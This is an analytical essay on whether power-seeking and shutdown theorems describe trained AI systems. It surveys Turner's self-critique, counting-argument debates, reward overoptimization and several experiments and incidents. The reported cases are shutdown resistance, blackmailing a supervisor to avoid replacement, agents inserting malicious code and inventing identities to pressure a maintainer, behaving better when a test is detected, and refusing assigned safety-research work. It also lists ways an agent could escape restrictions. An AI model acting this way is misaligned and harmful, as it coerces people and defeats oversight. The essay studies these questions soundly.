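Many defenders of the argument make a more modest claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. According to Tarsney, they reason that if agents with most goals tend to seek power, developers releasing a new agent can't be extremely confident that they have trained this tendency out of it, and that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be alarming enough. If agents didn't have this tendency to begin with, developers would have less to train out.

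*Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI systems to drivers, who may have many different destinations but nearly all sometimes need fuel. The comparison works well for Goal Realization and fairly well for Goal Pursuit. But drivers usually stop once the tank is full, and they pay for the fuel, so the comparison gives no reason to expect agents to take everything.

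Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede much of this in a reply to their critics. One critic had argued that countries seek power without destroying all their competitors, and that AI systems might likewise value power, but not enough to destroy humanity. The three philosophers sympathize with the general point and cite Gallow's results. But they answer that countries keep the peace partly by deterring one another, which requires roughly comparable strength, and that people might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. This is close to Tarsney's condition, since an agent that nobody can deter is more likely to gain near-absolute power at little risk.

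Cappelen and colleagues also suggest strengthening the argument with assumptions about how people treat AI systems. If people constantly destroy and replace these systems, take the products of their work and frustrate their goals, the systems' desire for survival or power is more likely to end in catastrophe. They divide the question into three: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. For example, chances of 50%, 40% and 20% multiply to 4%. That would be enough, because they treat instrumental convergence as one consideration among several and need it to lower the probability of successful alignment by only a few percentage points.

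The theorems bear mainly on the first of those three numbers, but they don't determine even that one. It also depends on which goals a system's training makes likely, what the system could gain by seeking power, and what it would lose by failing.

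## Whether the theorems describe trained systems

Alexander Turner, the lead author of both papers on power-seeking policies, has since become one of the harshest critics of how people use them. In 2021 Turner and colleagues accepted that trained policies are rarely optimal, but they expected their key conclusions to carry over because reinforcement learning researchers keep trying to bring trained policies closer to the optimum. Turner now thinks this expectation rested on a mistake about what rewards do to a network during training.

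### Reward as a goal and reward as a training signal

In the theorems, a reward function is the agent's goal. Turner argued in 2022 that reward plays a different part in the methods developers actually use. His argument concerns policy-gradient algorithms, which developers use to train most leading language models. After a network acts, the algorithm changes the network's settings to make that action more or less likely in similar situations. The simplest version of the rule is:

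change in settings = learning rate × reward × (direction that makes the action likelier)

Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of picking up a sock when it sees one. A single setting x determines that chance as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so x starts at 0. If the robot picks up the sock and the learning rate is 1, a reward of 1 raises x to 0.5 and the chance of picking up the next sock to 62%. A reward of 2 raises the chance to 73%, and a reward of 0 leaves it at 50%. The reward sets the size of the change, and the robot doesn't need to know that rewards exist.

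A trained agent might still come to want reward. Turner called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward over finishing the task when it can't do both. He doubted that training would usually produce one. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting litter in a bin. The robot's computations just before each reward are mostly about litter, so training mostly strengthens computations about litter.

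Turner argued that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people mostly want other things. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded object is always the only red one in view, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly.

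Textbooks prove that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent explores enough to discover every large reward. These proofs therefore count less against Turner's view than they seem to. He pointed out that such a learner would have to cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough, and that a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

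One of the better replies to Turner concerns AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which searches through possible continuations of a game before it moves. A critic argued that with enough search such a program finds the winning moves, whatever habits it picked up earlier. Turner disputes that this makes reward its goal. Another reply is that a simple training algorithm might produce a network that has itself learned to plan for reward. In 2025 Turner conceded that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A model trained on text about rewards may already reason about them when reinforcement learning starts, and the training could strengthen that reasoning. Turner now says experiments have to settle the matter.

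Even if Turner is right about reward, agents could still seek power. He too relies on instrumental convergence when he argues that a robot that cares about litter would leave its own reward button alone. Pressing the button would make the robot care about the button instead, and less litter would reach the bin. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the argument, remarked that such a robot might want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. Turner's argument does undermine any inference that treats a count of the reward functions a designer could write as a count of the goals a trained agent could have.

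### Turner's verdict on his own papers

Turner says the 2021 paper treats reward as the agent's goal "super strongly", and the 2022 paper with Tadepalli does so less strongly. He prefers the later paper because it also covers utility functions and learned policies, which gives it some chance of applying to realistic training. He has since added disclaimers about reward to the earlier paper, which he thinks make it passable, and he is still proud of it. When he released the 2022 paper, though, he worried that it would encourage a misguided way of thinking about AI as utility maximization.

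In 2024 he went further, writing that the belief that trained agents maximize reward had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named both papers. He had earlier preferred the second paper, so he had probably changed his mind about it.

Turner still worried that people would turn models into agents and give them large projects, that competition would push companies to automate decisions, and that governments would misuse the technology. He limited his argument to models trained on text and then lightly adjusted, and excluded systems deliberately trained to act on their own. When a commenter asked about training a model for a very long time on the outcomes of varied tasks, until it learned to pursue goals in general, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. His exclusion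 of such systems matters more now that developers routinely use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems.

Turner has not retracted the proofs, and he still thinks the theorems are somewhat informative about an agent that plans to satisfy an internal utility function. He no longer thinks they are very informative about policies that are optimal for a training reward, the subject of the 2021 paper.

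### A finished planner and an untrained network

Richard Ngo had pressed Turner on this point in an earlier online discussion. (Ngo was later the lead author of the position paper that credited Turner and colleagues with formalizing instrumental convergence.) He asked Turner to imagine a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet. Ngo argued that training it on a random reward function would probably give it strong instrumental goals, but that a randomly initialized neural network trained on the same function would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal.

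Suppose a random reward function gives a robot one point a minute for standing in a certain corner and a thousand points for assembling a radio. The theorem about optimal policies describes a planner, which will build the radio and avoid the off switch until it has finished. An untrained network may stumble into the corner, learn to stand there, and never discover the radio. It has no reason to resist the off switch because it has no plan that the switch would interrupt.

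Ngo also argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He said that the optimal policy in an environment like the real world is too complex for any physical system to compute, and that he could make useful predictions without knowing it. For example, he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the strategy game StarCraft, but could say with confidence that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would not take over the world.

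Turner replied that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start. He said he couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's opening move but could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. He argued that if people can see that most goals go better when the agent stays on, a superintelligent agent will see it too.

Ngo remained sceptical because he thought the goals a network can learn might differ greatly from the reward functions mathematicians can write down. He also thought training might be much better at producing agents that follow rules than agents that plan for consequences. In that case, agents could do well on almost any reward function without acquiring instrumental goals. Turner later wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree" about optimal policies, and that ignoring Ngo's advice had made his work much less useful.

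Turner's point about Kasparov still seems right for an agent that already has a goal and plans to achieve it. Current language models don't fit either of Ngo's cases neatly. They begin reinforcement learning after training on an enormous amount of text, much of it about people making plans, so they are unlikely to be as helpless as the robot in the corner. But they also already have habits and something like preferences, so they aren't planners that lack only a goal.

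### The argument against counting goals

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to counting possible goals at all. They respond to an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can gain power later. Joe Carlsmith had argued that a very wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would lead it to behave well for other reasons. By this reasoning, "more" schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

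Belrose and Pope answer with a parody, which concludes that we should expect training to produce a network that merely memorizes its training examples, though it usually doesn't. In the parody, there are "more" memorizers because they may do anything on new examples, whereas a network that handles new examples correctly must compute a fairly specific function.

One worked example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Counting numbers with leading zeros, there are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible tables that assign a sum to every pair. The training examples fix only 992 entries, which leaves 19,999^99,999,008 tables that fit them. A table picked at random from these would get about one new sum in 20,000 right. The share of tables that get more than half of the new sums right is too small for standard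 mathematical software to compute, yet the trained network handled sums it had never seen.

Networks can represent the bad tables, as Belrose and Pope show with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but got under 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Networks trained normally on the same data got 98.5% right. Ordinary training avoids the bad networks, even though their settings are often close to those of the good ones.

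Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nobody has a reason to favour any of them. The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, gives every event a 50% chance. Belrose and Pope add that the principle works for dice only because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often.

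Their criticism applies directly to the power-seeking theorems whenever someone treats a share of goals as a probability. Krakovna and Kramar's result concerns the share of training-compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown, and the tables that fit 992 sums are also training-compatible.

A defender might say that goals are different from answers to sums, because an advanced agent will have a general ability to plan and a separate "slot" for its goal, so changing the goal would redirect everything the agent does. Shuffling rewards in the theorems amounts to this kind of change. Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce such a design. A network with a replaceable goal has to keep information that would be useful only if its goal changed, and engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for its task.

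Even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in the way people fear. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. As the system generates more plans, they expect it to find ones that exploit flaws in the scoring program, such as cleaning the operating theatre over and over and never operating, rather than ones that involve blackmail or hacking. This is a fair point against assuming that every optimizer will seek power, but the example also illustrates how optimizing a proxy can fail, because the patient never gets the operation.

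Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument doesn't justify so low a figure, because refuting one reason to expect scheming doesn't rule out other reasons or show how often trained systems scheme.

### Replies to Belrose and Pope

Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments of his own, agreed that counting functions is a mistake but said that one should count the ways of implementing them. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one straight line passes through them, along with infinitely many wiggly curves. But many programs draw the line, because a programmer can take the shortest one and add any amount of useless text. A program for a wiggly curve needs most of its text to describe the wiggles. If every program text of a given length is equally likely, the straight line is much more likely than a wiggly curve.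 Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will learn addition, so the parody fails.

This repairs the method but makes the count much harder. Turner replied that nobody understands the settings of neural networks well enough to count how many would produce a schemer, and noted that Hubinger agreed. The power-seeking theorems don't help because they count reward functions, not the networks that would pursue them.

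Carlsmith defended a vaguer version of his argument with an example. Suppose we know only that a man called Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to guess that he probably ate Chinese food. Then we learn that he recently chose golf over the cinema, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our guess about the restaurant much. In the same way, learning that networks don't memorize need not tell us much about which goals they acquire. He granted that direct evidence of Bob's tastes would quickly outweigh the number of restaurants.

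Steven Byrnes's reply, in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, is more troubling. He argued that specifying helpfulness as the goal takes a longer description than pointing to whatever happens to be in memory. A preference for short descriptions could therefore favour an arbitrary goal, and most arbitrary goals are not helpfulness. A sufficiently capable schemer would also give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so training could not rule the goal out. But Byrnes accepted that counting provides negligible evidence of catastrophe if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, and he doubted that counting was a good way to think about the language models of the time.

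*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle in geometry. An equilateral triangle is inscribed in a circle, and a line is drawn across the circle at random. The puzzle is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle, but "at random" has no meaning until somebody specifies the procedure. The probability is one in three if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, one in two if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and one in four if we choose its midpoint at random.

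One reader objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, however one measured it. The writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The writer supposed that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The two eventually agreed that counting provides some evidence, but that the details of training matter far more.

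### How inductive bias decides the matter

Inductive bias can completely overturn a conclusion drawn from counting goals, or leave it almost unchanged. Suppose 1,001 goals fit everything a robot did in training. One leads the robot to let its owner switch it off, and the other thousand lead it to resist. Suppose also that training favours goals with short descriptions, so that each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability.

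If only one of a thousand possible goals would lead the robot to accept shutdown, and each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability, the robot's likely behaviour depends on how long the descriptions are. If that goal takes 10 bits to describe and each of the others takes 30, each of the others is about a million times less likely, and all of them together are about a thousand times less likely. The robot then has a 99.9% chance of accepting shutdown. If each of the others takes only 15 bits, each is only 32 times less likely, and together they give the robot a 97% chance of resisting. Acceptance is more likely than resistance only if the difference in length is more than about 10 bits, and nobody knows how to measure such a difference in a real network.

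The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the moved coin gives a hint about whether the theorems describe trained systems. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that the researchers could fix this behavior by putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training levels. The agent then learned to go for the coin, even though an astronomical number of strange goals would still have fitted that training, such as going for the coin only in layouts the agent had already seen.

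A small change in the data had a far larger effect on behaviour than on the number of goals that fitted the data, which is evidence against treating all training-compatible goals as equally likely. This doesn't contradict Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, because they state equal likelihood as an assumption. It also doesn't guarantee that training will teach an agent to accept shutdown as easily as it teaches one to collect a coin, since the first CoinRun agent also learned a simple goal, but the wrong one.

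### What an experiment would have to test

To test the power-seeking theorems directly, researchers could train many agents by the same method but shuffle which outcomes earn each one the reward. They would then put the agents in a new situation with an off switch and count how many avoided being switched off. If a large majority did, and if the proportion rose with the number of alternatives to being off, the theorems would have predicted something about trained systems.

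In the best-known experiments on language models, researchers take a few finished models, which companies have trained to follow instructions, and vary the instructions or the story in the prompt. These experiments can show whether a model resists shutdown, but not whether it does so because most goals favour resisting.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

The proxy theorem has a closer experimental counterpart than the power-seeking theorems do. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward models, networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used ratings from a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on those ratings to serve as proxies, then optimized a language model to get high scores from these proxies.

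The proxy's score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose, reached a peak and then fell. When the language model generated many answers and the proxy picked the best, the large model's score roughly followed the formula

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far optimization has moved the language model's answers from where they started, and a and b depend on the proxy. With a at 1 and b at 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls back to zero when d is 10. Larger proxies did better. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar declines in methods that don't use a separate reward model, often before the first pass through the training data was complete.

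These curves look like the path of the recommendation system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where utility also rises and then falls. The resemblance is limited, because the proxies in the experiments were imperfect copies of the whole standard. They did not leave out a known attribute, and no fixed budget forced one good thing down as another went up. The theorems about random errors therefore describe them better. The "true" score also came from another network, so the curves measure how far the two networks' scores diverged, and only indirectly what a person would have lost. The curves confirm that optimizing a proxy can stop helping and start to hurt, but not that the harm is unlimited.

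### Shutdown tests

In 2025 the research group Palisade tested whether language models would let a script switch them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses the published version by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which covers thirteen leading models. Each model had to solve a list of mathematics problems and run a command to get the next one. Partway through, it received a warning that the next use of the command would start a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

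The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave the instruction priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed that the models were confused about what people wanted, because they had been told to finish the problems and had also been given an instruction that seemed to conflict with that. When the researchers told three leading models how to shut themselves down, which was to keep requesting the next problem, resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that they had to shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped.

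That last result is the most informative. An agent that wanted to survive should resist permanent deletion at least as strongly as an interruption, but these models stopped resisting when they learned they would be deleted. They seem to have been trying to follow their instructions and to have treated the script as an obstacle. This fits the simple argument that a robot fetching milk has a reason to stay on until it gets back, but not the idea that the models had acquired some other goal and were protecting it.

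Thorstad accepts that the tests are some evidence of resistance in current models, but finds them weak evidence that an AI would resist shutdown when it was about to cause a catastrophe. The tests used a single harmless task, and he thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4. He suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This seems too generous, because two of the twelve resisted at least 88% of the time until somebody told them not to, and the people in charge of a dangerous system may not get the wording right at the first attempt.

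The test results resemble what the shutdown theorems predict but don't confirm it. The models had one goal, which the researchers had given them, and a clear instruction usually changed their behavior. The DeepMind result is evidence against a survival drive in the models tested, but it is consistent with the theorems, since shutdown can be optimal for an agent whose goal is to obey its user.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

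Anthropic tested a harsher way of avoiding shutdown. In Thorstad's account, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) extended the test to sixteen models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment*. In one version, the prompt gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, and the emails included an announcement that another system would replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time in this version, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time.

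The main alternative explanation is that the models were playing out a story. The researchers acknowledged that they had put the affair and the shutdown side by side and removed the gentler options. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of the cases where it said the situation was real and in 7% of those where it said it was a test. This difference is some evidence against play-acting, because one would expect a model to blackmail more often when it thinks nothing is at stake. But a model's remark about whether it is in a test may itself be part of the story, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

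The shutdown theorems don't predict the blackmail, because they don't cover what an agent will do to other people to stay on. That depends on how averse the agent is to doing it. The household robot, for example, could either ask its owner to leave it on or lock the owner in the cellar. The experiment provides some evidence that several models aren't averse enough, at least in fictional scenarios. The result only resembles the conclusion that the theorems' users want to draw, because the researchers supplied the goal, the threat and the means.

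### Following one model through its training

If reinforcement learning makes models more goal-directed, and if most goals favour seeking power, one might expect power-seeking to increase during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this increase in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released versions from many points in its training. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example by running its code against tests.

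They gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark whose scenarios include hiding unwanted behaviour, evading shutdown and self-copying. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored how far each response expressed such reasoning. The table shows how many responses scored at least 0.5.

| Stage of training | Tasks out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 | 25% |
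| After learning from preferences between answers | 29 | 38% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22% |
| RLVR, final version | 9 | 12% |

Most of the rise happened before reinforcement learning began, when the model was learning which of two answers people prefer. The peak at step 200 may be partly noise. The versions just before and after the peak scored 26 and 29, and GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on only 55% of the responses at the peak. Two judges that each flagged half of the responses at random would agree on 50%.

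The later fall is better supported. Between the first version in the table and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing such reasoning and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final version's responses. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36% to 22%. Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the wording of the prompts could explain the pattern, since 41 of the 76 describe the behaviour in openly harmful terms. Differences in wording accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores, and the fall was unchanged after they removed a statistical trace of the harmful wording.

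They suggest that RLVR narrows a model's behaviour towards the kinds of reasoning that its checking programs reward, and so creates less open-ended pressure towards power than other kinds of reinforcement learning might. Another possible explanation is that responses were limited to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which a model trained to reason at length can easily exceed. If later versions reasoned for longer before answering, GPT-4o may have been given more unfinished reasoning and fewer decisions.

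The study is evidence against the simple expectation that more reinforcement learning brings more instrumental reasoning. It has little bearing on the theorems, because the model wrote about scenarios but could not act in them, its training used one set of rewards rather than many shuffled ones, and its seven billion parameters make it small by current standards. It does bear on Turner and Tadepalli's suggestion that better training methods will tend to produce agents that seek power, since the most thoroughly trained version expressed the least interest in seeking power.

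### An incident outside the laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported mixed results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often openly refused to take part in safety-related work, which is a nuisance but very different from pretending to help.

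In July 2026 other agents took unauthorized actions in the real world. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a routine test of hacking skills. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says that no harm resulted.

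In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an analysis of why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked the project. The researchers replayed the situation and varied the information given to the model. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, which counts against the obvious innocent explanation that it had mistaken the target for part of the exercise. When the researchers asked separately about such an attack, its answers often described attacking as harmful. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

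Thorstad himself distinguishes understanding that an act is wrong from being motivated to avoid it. He had found it reassuring that GPT-4o gave sensible moral reasons for not infecting people with tumours. Mythos 5 could often give the sensible answer too, but it attacked anyway when the attack served its task, which is the strongest evidence so far for his distinction.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem is the formal result that comes closest to describing the incident. Their agent takes resources from any region it cares little about if those resources help it elsewhere. The maintainer's project was such a region, and control of it would have been useful for the test. But the theorem assumes this indifference and can't explain how training and the test conditions produced it here. The testers also gave the model a narrow task, and its safeguards against hacking were switched off, so the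 incident doesn't show whether agents with many different goals would have done the same.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also wrote more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may be partly due to better detection of tests.

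## What a model would need to contain to bear on catastrophe

The theorems concern agents that avoid an off switch, take resources or neglect what a proxy leaves out. None of them describes how such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe for humanity. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson asked what a model would have to contain before anyone could use it to judge whether AI might kill everyone. They took no position on whether it will.

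### An extinction-level Goodhart's law

One starting point is the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. It is weak because it concerns only extreme optimization. Someone could accept it and still expect no catastrophe because they think no real system will ever optimize that hard.

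A quantitative version would specify how much optimization is dangerous. A companion post, *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, separates two easily confused claims, first that every wrong goal has some dangerous level of optimization, and second that a single level is dangerous for every wrong goal. Suppose that in an endless list of wrong goals, the first becomes dangerous at 10 units of optimization, the second at 20, the third at 30 and so on. Then the first claim is true and the second is false.

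Kovarik and colleagues give an argument for the hypothesis with four premises:

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An agent with a wrong goal has an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. The agent might also kill people to stop them from interfering.
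4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent.

To illustrate the fourth premise, they imagine drawing a chalk circle around a robot and telling it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot without that instruction, rub out the chalk, or use a trick nobody foresaw.

### What the model must include

They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to get there first. Alice and Bob can examine this argument without predicting the flight exactly, but they need a model in which the Moon moves and the flight takes time. If the Moon stands still in the model, the rocket lands, and they have learned nothing about Bob's objection.

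Meeting these conditions doesn't make a model good enough. The Moon travels at about one kilometre per second, so a rocket aimed at its position at launch will miss by some 260,000 kilometres if the flight takes three days. If the flight took ten minutes, the Moon would move only 600 kilometres, less than its radius, and the rocket would hit it. The model must therefore also include the Moon's size, which Bob never mentioned.

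Applied to the argument about extinction, the same method gives these conditions:

- **Human concepts:** the things people care about can't be basic ingredients of the model. If the agent has one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm", the designer can simply forbid the second.
- **Disruption:** the agent can alter or dismantle virtually anything.
- **Extinction:** some outcome stands for the death of everyone. A crash in a boat-racing game is not enough.
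- **Escape:** the agent has at least one way around restrictions. There might be other agents that react flexibly to what it does, it might be able to copy itself, the restrictions might be part of the environment, or the environment might work in ways the designer doesn't know about.
- **Accuracy:** the modeller has at least tried to represent the real thing. The rules of chess are a good model of a chess game but not of a medieval war.

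In an online discussion of *Extinction Risks from AI*, one commenter proposed that a model of literal extinction must also include incentives to keep people alive, because an AI that cares nothing for them might still do so if another AI offered it something in return. This example shows that the list of conditions depends on which outcome one chooses, although the method does not, as Kovarik had told another critic.

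### How the theorems measure up

Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to any finite MDP with the right structure, so in principle it could apply to one that described a whole village in detail. But nobody could check whether one set of options in such an MDP contains a copy of another. In the MDPs that people can check, states have no parts to dismantle, and shutdown represents the end of the agent, not the deaths of the villagers.

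Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can represent extinction, because one of the attributes could be the number of people alive. However, the attributes are basic ingredients, so a designer who can see the full list can easily solve the model's problem. If a and b share 10 units, the designer can tell the robot to maximise the smaller of the two, and it will split the units evenly. Real designers don't have such a list. In *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, the introduction to a series of posts, Kovarik conjectures that the extinction law is false, with some caveats, in every environment simple enough to analyse formally. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also can't escape, because it can't refuse when the owner changes its proxy or switches it off.

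Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closest to a model that bears on catastrophe. In their Bit Universe, the agent can burn nearly every bit in the human region, which could reasonably stand for extinction. But the people there don't bargain, hide or fight back. The agent is not part of any region, so nobody can damage it, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it has a special status in the model's laws of physics. They can include other agents only by assuming that their agent can already predict how the others will respond.

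| Result | People | Other agents | Learning | Outcome that could stand for extinction | What someone could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | No | No | No | A state, if the modeller labels it so | How often agents with shuffled goals avoid shutdown |
| Krakovna and Kramar | No | No | The goal must fit the training | The same | The same, after training |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | An owner with preferences | The owner, in the version with regular checks | No | An attribute at its minimum | Proxy score against true utility |
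| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | A label on one region | Only if predictable | No | A region stripped bare | Energy gained and spent |

An observer could use the quantities in the last column to judge whether a real system resembles one of the models, but not to estimate how likely that system is to cause a catastrophe.

### Could anyone solve such a model?

Kovarik and colleagues add a condition for anyone who wants rigorous results. For each goal of interest, a team of outstanding experts should be able to find a strategy and prove that it is nearly optimal. Simple MDPs and some variants of poker meet this condition, but the real world doesn't. Each of the other conditions seems to make a model more complex, so a model that met them all might be too complex to solve. Experiments could replace proofs, but the informative ones might require building ever more powerful AI, which would be dangerous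 if the hypothesis is true. They conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

This suspicion is unproven, and their condition about solving the model is stricter than it needs to be. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, mentions the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Nobody has solved the game on large boards, but a short proof shows that the first player can always win. The game can't end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had it, the first could place a stone anywhere and then win with the same strategy, since an extra stone never hurts, so the second player can't have it. A model of AI might likewise be too complicated to solve and still allow a proof about how it ends. Turner and colleagues'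 theorem already describes optimal policies without finding any. But such proofs usually rely on a symmetry, and a realistic model may have very few symmetries.

Kovarik hopes these ideas will help with advocacy, since many sceptics doubt the risk because it has no rigorous model. If he is right, the absence of a model is poor evidence that AI is safe. It is not evidence of danger either, so anyone who thinks a good model is impossible has to base a high probability of doom on something else.

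### Cowen's two ingredients

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, his April 2023 reply to Hendrycks, Cowen named two simple ideas he wanted in any model, including that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. As evidence, he noted that users already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He admitted that the long-run effect is unclear, since some people might want ruthless AIs, but said he doesn't look for ruthlessness in his own employees. For him the main question was whether the resulting system would be reasonably decentralized and cooperative.

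The second ingredient was the contract, which economists study as a way for a principal, such as an employer, to motivate an agent whose effort it can't observe. Suppose an AI manages a project that will earn 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 90% if the AI works hard and 50% if it doesn't, and hard work costs the AI 20. The owner lets the AI keep the earnings in return for a fixed fee of 60. The AI then gains 10 on average if it works hard and loses 10 on average if it doesn't, so it works hard even if nobody is watching.

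Cowen had this kind of result in mind when he suggested that people might get the best possible outcome from risk-neutral AIs, which care only about averages. A risk-averse AI would dislike the 10% chance of working hard and losing 80. The owner would have to bear some of that risk, which would give the AI less reason to work. Cowen expected such AIs to shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work. If they stopped working altogether, people might stop investing in them, which leads back to his first ingredient.

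All this assumes somebody can make the AI pay the fee. If it can keep the earnings and refuse to pay, it averages 70 from working hard instead of 10.

The Price equation in Hendrycks's paper can represent users' choices, but none of the theorems includes them. Adding them could change the results a great deal. Suppose that three-quarters of trained agents would resist being switched off, as in Krakovna and Kramar's bound with three rooms. If users make four copies of every agent that accepts shutdown and one of every agent that resists, 57% of the next generation will accept it. But users can select only for what they can see. If they reward an AI for pleasing answers and can't check whether those answers are true, they are selecting for a proxy, and the incomplete-proxy theorem suggests that truth may suffer.

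The theorems have slightly more to do with contracts. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the owner revises the robot's proxy at intervals, much as an employer might renegotiate, although the robot has no interests of its own to bargain over. Waser and Hall had earlier argued that trade and cooperation are also useful to almost any intelligent agent. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only as long as force would gain it less. This is relevant to when contracts fail, but the model contains no contracts and nobody to enforce them.

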